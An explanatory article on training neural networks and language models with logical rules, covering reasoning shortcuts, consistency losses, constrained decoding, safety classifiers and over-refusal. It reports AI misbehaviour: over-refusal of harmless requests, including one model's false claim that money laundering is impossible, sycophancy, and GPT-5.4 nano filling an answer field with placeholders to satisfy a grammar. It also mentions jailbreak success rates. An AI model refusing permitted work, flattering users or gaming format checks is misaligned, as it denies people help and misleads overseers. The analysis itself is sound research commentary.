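The theory behind the method assumes that images of the same concept lie closest to the same prototype. This is easy for digits but probably much harder for a street scene that contains many concepts at once. The method also works best with a labeled example of every concept. On Kand-Logic, leaving one concept unlabeled lowered the score from 0.94 to 0.65, and leaving two unlabeled lowered it to 0.42.

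MNIST-EvenOdd also shows that training may not find the correct concepts even when every shortcut has been removed in theory. The training pairs are 0 + 6, 2 + 8, 4 + 6 and 4 + 8 for even digits, and 1 + 5, 3 + 7, 1 + 9 and 3 + 9 for odd ones. Takemura and colleagues found that these pairs allow 35 wrong readings. Once 4 and 9 are fixed, the sums determine all the other digits, so labelling those two leaves only the correct reading. Yet when Andolfi and Giunchiglia labelled every 4 and 9, DeepProbLog scored only 0.01. Its score reached 0.96 when they added a term that encourages the network to use all the concepts.

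### Differentiable logic programming

Takemura and Inoue use no concept labels and change how training applies the rules. They write the rules as a matrix in which each column stands for one statement, such as "the image is a 6", or its negation. Each rule becomes a test for a violation. The rule for the missing 6 is violated if the upside-down image is a 9 and the original is not a 6. The Łukasiewicz loss measures the degree of violation as max(0, P − Q), where P is the probability of "9" and Q is the probability of "6". For the earlier probabilities of 0.7 and 0.01, the loss is 0.69.

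The matrix method recognised 92.3 per cent of the unlabelled 6s, and DeepStochLog, which expresses rules as a grammar, recognised 97.7 per cent. Semantic loss, DeepProbLog and NeurASP, another system that combines networks with logic programs, recognised none. When the researchers hid the 9s instead, the matrix method recognised 65.6 per cent of them and DeepStochLog 96.2 per cent.

Takemura and Inoue attribute their result to the direct link between each output and one logical statement, which they say forces the network to give a definite answer. The formula alone doesn't force this, since P = Q = 0.5 also gives a violation of 0. NeurASP has the same kind of link and still failed, while DeepStochLog succeeded without it. Takemura and Inoue acknowledge that the link is not sufficient and that the way training searches for a solution also matters.

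They also tested the method on reasoning shortcuts, using sums of the digits 0 to 4. They began with four sums and then added more:

| Sums in the training data | Readings that fit | Matrix method, digits correct (%) | NeurASP (%) | Semantic loss (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0+0, 0+1, 2+3, 2+4 | 3 | 41.1 | 41.1 | 19.1 |
| The same and 0+2 | 1 | 68.3 | 97.4 | 19.1 |
| The same, 0+2 and 0+3 | 1 | 80.1 | 91.7 | 19.4 |
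| The same, 0+2 and 0+4 | 1 | 81.8 | 99.4 | 23.2 |
| The same, 0+2, 0+3 and 0+4 | 1 | 99.5 | 99.3 | 27.1 |

With the first four sums, the matrix method also learned a shortcut. Its score of 41.1 per cent matches that of a network that reads only 0 and 1 correctly, since those digits make up 41 per cent of the test images. Adding 0 + 2 = 2 removes every shortcut, because 0 + 0 = 0 already fixes the meaning of 0. The errors in the later rows must therefore come from training that failed to find the only correct reading. Semantic loss did worst at this, scoring close to a network that always answers 0.

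The matrix method therefore needs rules and answer labels that already determine what the concepts mean. Takemura and Inoue tested it only on handwritten digits, and its recognition of unlabelled 6s fell to 42.4 per cent on digits from a different collection.

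## Rules and safety penalties in language models

Some rules for a language model's output can be stated exactly. For example, a model that answers yes to "Is an albatross a bird?" should answer no to "Is an albatross not a bird?", and a program can check whether a file follows the grammar of its format. "Do not help with harm" has no exact form, because no formula separates harmful text from harmless text. Most safety training therefore uses a second network that learns from people's judgements to score how harmful each response is, and penalises the model for high scores.

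A program can always determine whether an output breaks an exact rule, whereas a learned score can be inaccurate, and training can push the model towards the responses that are scored wrongly. Exact rules have some use in safety. *A Pseudo-Semantic Loss for Autoregressive Models with Logical Constraints* (2023) applied an approximate version of semantic loss to GPT-2, an early text generator, and reduced its toxic output more than competing training methods did.

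### Training a model's answers to agree

Recent models still fail simple tests of logic. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) found that models gave the same answer to a question and its negation in 37 to 71 per cent of cases. An example is answering "Madrid" to "What is not the capital of Spain?"

Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025), in *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, used semantic loss to make a model's answers consistent with each other. They asked the model yes-or-no questions and treated the probability of "yes" as the model's probability that each fact is true. Suppose the rule is "if a daffodil is a flower, it is mortal", and the model gives 0.9 to "flower" and 0.3 to "mortal". The rule fails with probability 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, so the loss is −ln 0.37, or 0.99.

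The model could satisfy the rule by lowering the probability that a daffodil is a flower, so the researchers also required the "if" part to match its known truth value. Only "yes" to both questions then satisfies the rule. That pair of answers has probability 0.27, which gives a loss of 1.31, and training raises the probability of "yes" to each question. In this form, the rule works much like an extra label for the second fact.

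The first test used Macaw-Large, a question-answering model with 770 million weights. The factual score below is F1, and consistency is the share of rules that hold, counting only rules whose "if" part the model labels true.

| Labelled facts used in training | Factual score, ordinary training | Factual score, rules | Consistency, ordinary training | Consistency, rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None that appear only as conclusions | 0.03 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.99 |
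| 5% of all facts | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| 10% of all facts | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| 75% of all facts | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

As in the image experiments, the benefit disappeared once the labels covered most of what the rules could add. The gain in the top row is exaggerated, because the model scored 0.81 before any of this training. About 90 per cent of the facts were false, and ordinary training taught the model to answer "false" to nearly everything. Its consistency was still 0.72, which shows that a model can be fairly consistent even when its answers are almost useless.

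A second experiment, on Llama-2-7B, compared different rules. The average covers six measures, three of which appear in the table.

| Training | Factual score | Implications from known facts hold | Statement and negation get opposite answers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| Ordinary, on labelled facts | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Negation rule | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
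| Implication rules | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.66 |
| Both kinds of rule | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.80 |

After training on implications alone, the model almost never gave opposite answers to a statement and its negation. Adding the negation rule fixed this but lowered the factual score from 0.98 to 0.75. The combined rules also raised the model's perplexity from 52.3 to 62.2, meaning it became somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, although Calanzone and colleagues describe fluency as unharmed.

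The rules carried over only partly to new material. When the researchers trained the model on six broad categories, such as "dog" and "boat", and tested it on narrower ones, the factual score rose from 0.21 to 0.72. But consistency on reversed implications ("if it is not an animal, it is not a bird") fell from 0.84 to 0.59.

In *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) propose a similar approach for many other faults. One is sycophancy, in which a model changes its answer to suit the user's opinion. The corresponding rule is that prompts that differ only in the stated opinion should get equivalent answers. They keep the usual training objective alongside such rules, because a model could satisfy consistency alone trivially, for example by giving every question the same answer. They also cite a controlled experiment in which consistency training made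 sycophancy worse.

### Forcing text to follow a grammar

Software that reads a model's output often needs a strict format, such as JSON, which stores data in named fields. Constrained decoding guarantees the format. Before the model chooses each token, a program removes every token that would break the format and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one.

Constrained decoding differs from conditioning on the complete output being valid. Suppose an answer can start with A (probability 0.6) or B (0.4), and the grammar allows only one continuation after each. That continuation has probability 0.1 after A and 0.9 after B, so the two valid answers have probabilities of 0.06 and 0.36. Conditioning would raise these to about 0.14 and 0.86. Constrained decoding keeps both first tokens, because either can lead to a valid answer, and then forces the continuation, so the final probabilities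 are 0.6 and 0.4.

If the answer starting with B is correct, its probability still rises, from 0.36 to 0.40. *Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) proves that constrained decoding never makes the correct answer less likely, provided that this answer satisfies the rule and that the prompt and the model's earlier reasoning stay the same. Reported losses of accuracy must therefore come from cases that do not meet these conditions.

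One such case is a grammar that prevents the model from writing out its reasoning. A model performs a limited amount of computation per token, so it can solve harder problems by writing out intermediate steps. *CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) proves that a grammar with only a finite set of answers, such as "yes" and "no", prevents a model from solving some problems that it could otherwise solve in steps. One example is determining whether a route connects two points in a network. The proof assumes that two classes of problems differ in difficulty, as most theorists believe.

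The proposed remedy, CRANE, lets the model reason freely and applies the grammar only between special markers. It was tested on word problems whose answers are formulas (GSM-Symbolic) and on translating English into formal logic (FOLIO).

| Task and model | Free reasoning, no grammar (% correct) | Grammar throughout (%) | Free reasoning, then grammar (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Symbolic, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 29 | 29 | 38 |
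| GSM-Symbolic, Llama-3.1-8B | 30 | 26 | 33 |
| GSM-Symbolic, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 21 | 13 | 31 |
| FOLIO, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 18.7 | 28.1 | 31.0 |
| FOLIO, Llama-3.1-8B | 32.0 | 39.4 | 46.3 |

The full grammar lowered accuracy on the word problems by up to 8 points compared with free reasoning. The grammar used on FOLIO, which allowed reasoning in comments, raised accuracy by up to 9 points. Much of that gain probably came from valid syntax, since the share of Qwen's translations that a logic program could read rose from 54 to 77 per cent.

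Asking a language model for a specific output format can reduce its accuracy more than enforcing the format does. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested six open models on science, mathematics and logic. Average accuracy was 61.5 per cent with free text, 57.3 per cent when the prompt asked for a format, and 55.7 per cent when a grammar also enforced it. Enforcement did raise the share of valid outputs from 55.7 to 92.2 per cent. When the models answered freely and reformatted the answer in a second step, accuracy improved significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened in two.

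Three newer closed models lost little or no accuracy when the prompt asked for a format. But enforcing a grammar for the XML data format on one of them, GPT-5.4 nano, cut its mathematics score from 88.9 to 29.5 per cent. The model filled the answer field with placeholders, such as a promise to solve the problem, which satisfied the grammar but didn't answer the question.

Lee and colleagues found that enforcing a grammar caused a small average loss, whereas Nguyen and colleagues found gains when the prompt and format stayed the same. Their scoring methods may explain part of the difference. Lee and colleagues tried to recover correct answers from badly formatted text, while Nguyen and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if a program could not extract it. Enforcing a grammar can therefore improve scores more under the second method.

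Rules about the answer helped more than rules about its format. In one of Nguyen and colleagues' tasks, the model had to join the last letters of four names, and the rule allowed only four-letter answers. Such rules improved accuracy by up to 17.4 per cent. Rules about the reasoning had mixed effects. Forcing models to begin with "Let's think step by step" usually helped, but it lowered one model's accuracy on competition mathematics by 6.6 per cent.

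Small models seem to gain the most from reasoning before a grammar constrains their output. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) tested models with 1 to 14 billion weights by having them write an unconstrained draft first, and the smaller models improved most.

### From a written safety rule to a score

To reward a model for following a rule about harm, a team must first decide how to judge compliance. In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) gave human labellers a written instruction to count a response as unsafe if it contains information that could cause harm or help someone break the law, whatever the user's intention. The labellers applied this instruction to 2,500 pairs of prompts and responses. A language model trained on their labels then scored new responses from 0 (safe) to 1 (unsafe), and this score became the penalty in training.

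Training therefore relies on the classifier's scores, which only approximate the written rule. An earlier method, Safe RLHF, trained its classifier partly on people's choices of the less harmful of two responses. A classifier trained this way can learn to give a harmless response a high cost because the other response was even safer. In one example, Safe RLHF's classifier gave advice to call a locksmith a cost of 0.80, while the new classifier gave it 0.05.

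On 1,000 labelled responses, the earlier classifier marked 422 of the 466 safe ones as unsafe. The new classifier, trained on the same data, marked only 22 of the safe responses as unsafe, but it missed 8 of the 534 unsafe ones, while the earlier classifier missed none. Safe responses marked as unsafe act like rule noise, so if they are common, even a moderate λ can teach a model to avoid useful responses.

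A low safety penalty also doesn't mean that a response is good. When asked how to launder money through a business, the model trained with the new classifier replied that this is impossible because it is illegal. The researchers count the reply as safe, but it is false. The written instruction also doesn't account for intention, so a chemistry teacher's legitimate explanation would count as unsafe if someone could misuse it.

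### Safety weights and over-refusal

Over-refusal, also called false refusal, is the refusal of harmless requests. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, measure it as the share of harmless prompts that a model refuses, as judged by another language model. Their test prompts are 100 everyday instructions and 250 harmless requests that sound dangerous. They note that stronger safety measures tend to increase over-refusal, because a model's internal responses to harmful and harmless prompts partly overlap.

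Pandit and colleagues train the model to maximise

average helpfulness − λ × max(average cost − d, 0)

where d is the permitted cost. If helpfulness scores lie between −R and R, they state that λ = R/ε is enough to keep the best model's average cost below d + ε. The argument seems to require 2R/ε, because the best and worst scores differ by 2R. With R = 1 and ε = 0.1, λ would have to be 20. Even then, the limit applies to the average cost, so individual responses can exceed it.

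The test of the weight λ compares only two settings. In one, λ varied between 3 and 10 during training, and nearly half of the unsafe responses to jailbreak prompts, which disguise harmful requests, moved into the safe region (a cost below 0.5). In the other, λ was fixed at 30, and every tested response was in the safe region, but helpfulness scores fell substantially. Because λ varied in one setting and was fixed in the other, its size may not explain the whole result.

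"Safe region" refers to the classifier's score. In a separate test of the method, the classifier marked 898 responses as safe, and people judged 56 of them unsafe.

The fall in helpfulness is partly unexpected. Some loss is inevitable when a model stops answering harmful requests. But once the average cost is within the limit, the penalty is zero, so a larger λ should make no difference. The high λ may have made training push the cost further below the limit than necessary.

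A better classifier can improve safety and helpfulness together. Pandit and colleagues combined the old and new classifiers with two kinds of penalty, and people judged the responses.

| Classifier | Penalty weight | Safe (%) | Safe and helpful (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Adjusted during training | 64.0 | 59.2 |
| Earlier | Fixed | 70.3 | 63.0 |
| New | Adjusted during training | 75.3 | 65.6 |
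| New | Fixed | 93.6 | 90.3 |

Changing only the classifier raised the share of safe responses by 11.3 points, changing only the penalty raised it by 6.3, and changing both raised it by 29.6. The prompts came from the researchers' own collection, so the gains might be smaller on other prompts.

In *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, Liu, Fu and Ho (2026) varied the weight on a different kind of constraint in models that improve by training on problems they generate themselves. After 500 steps of this training, a small Llama model refused 72 per cent of harmful requests, down from 96 per cent. The researchers identified a "safety circuit", a group of less than 2 per cent of the model's internal features that strongly affects refusal. Switching it off cut refusals from 96 to 49 per cent, while changing random features had no consistent effect.

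The penalty grows as the circuit's activity departs from its original level. It constrains the model's internal activity and is not a logical rule, because it doesn't specify which outputs are allowed. As the penalty's weight, λ, rose from 0 to 0.5, refusal of harmful requests rose to about 90 per cent. At 0.8, the value the paper recommends, refusal exceeded 95 per cent, with over-refusal below 18 per cent. Higher values sharply increased over-refusal and slightly reduced the model's other abilities. Elsewhere, the paper gives λ as 0.1 in its main experiments, so the exact values are uncertain.

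At an over-refusal rate near 18 per cent, a model would refuse about one in six everyday requests. A very heavy penalty should return the circuit to its original activity, so over-refusal should approach the original model's rate. A rise above that rate would suggest that the penalty had disrupted training in some other way.

Li and Kasneci set a limit on over-refusal instead of choosing a penalty weight. They study steering vectors, which are added to a model's internal activity to change its behaviour and can weaken its safety as a side effect. Their method removes the part of the vector that weakens safety, and uses Lagrange multipliers to limit increases in over-refusal and loss of the intended behaviour. On Qwen2.5-7B, steering had raised the success rate of jailbreak attacks from 24.5 to 35.0 per cent, and the correction lowered it to 15.7 per cent. They report little effect on over-refusal,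 but this depends on how well training satisfied the constraints and is not guaranteed.

### Comparison with small networks

As with small networks, a moderate weight improved safety with little loss of performance, and a heavier one made the model less useful. But in the 2018 driving study and most of the shielded games, danger or violations also increased at very high λ. Neither Pandit and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues report such an increase. Their results look more like the ordinary trade-off between accuracy and compliance in Wang and colleagues' theory.

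The comparison is otherwise only an analogy. A weight of 0.5 on internal activity and a weight of 30 on a cost score multiply quantities with different scales, so neither helps to choose λ for a logical rule. Over-refusal also differs from task error. The driving study measured steering error and danger on the same recordings, whereas language-model studies measure refusals of harmful and harmless requests on separate sets of prompts.

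The theory also assumes a fixed set of inputs and a fixed rule for evaluating outputs. In reinforcement learning, the language model generates the responses that the classifier evaluates. Changing λ changes those responses, and a classifier that was accurate on the old ones may be less accurate on the new ones.
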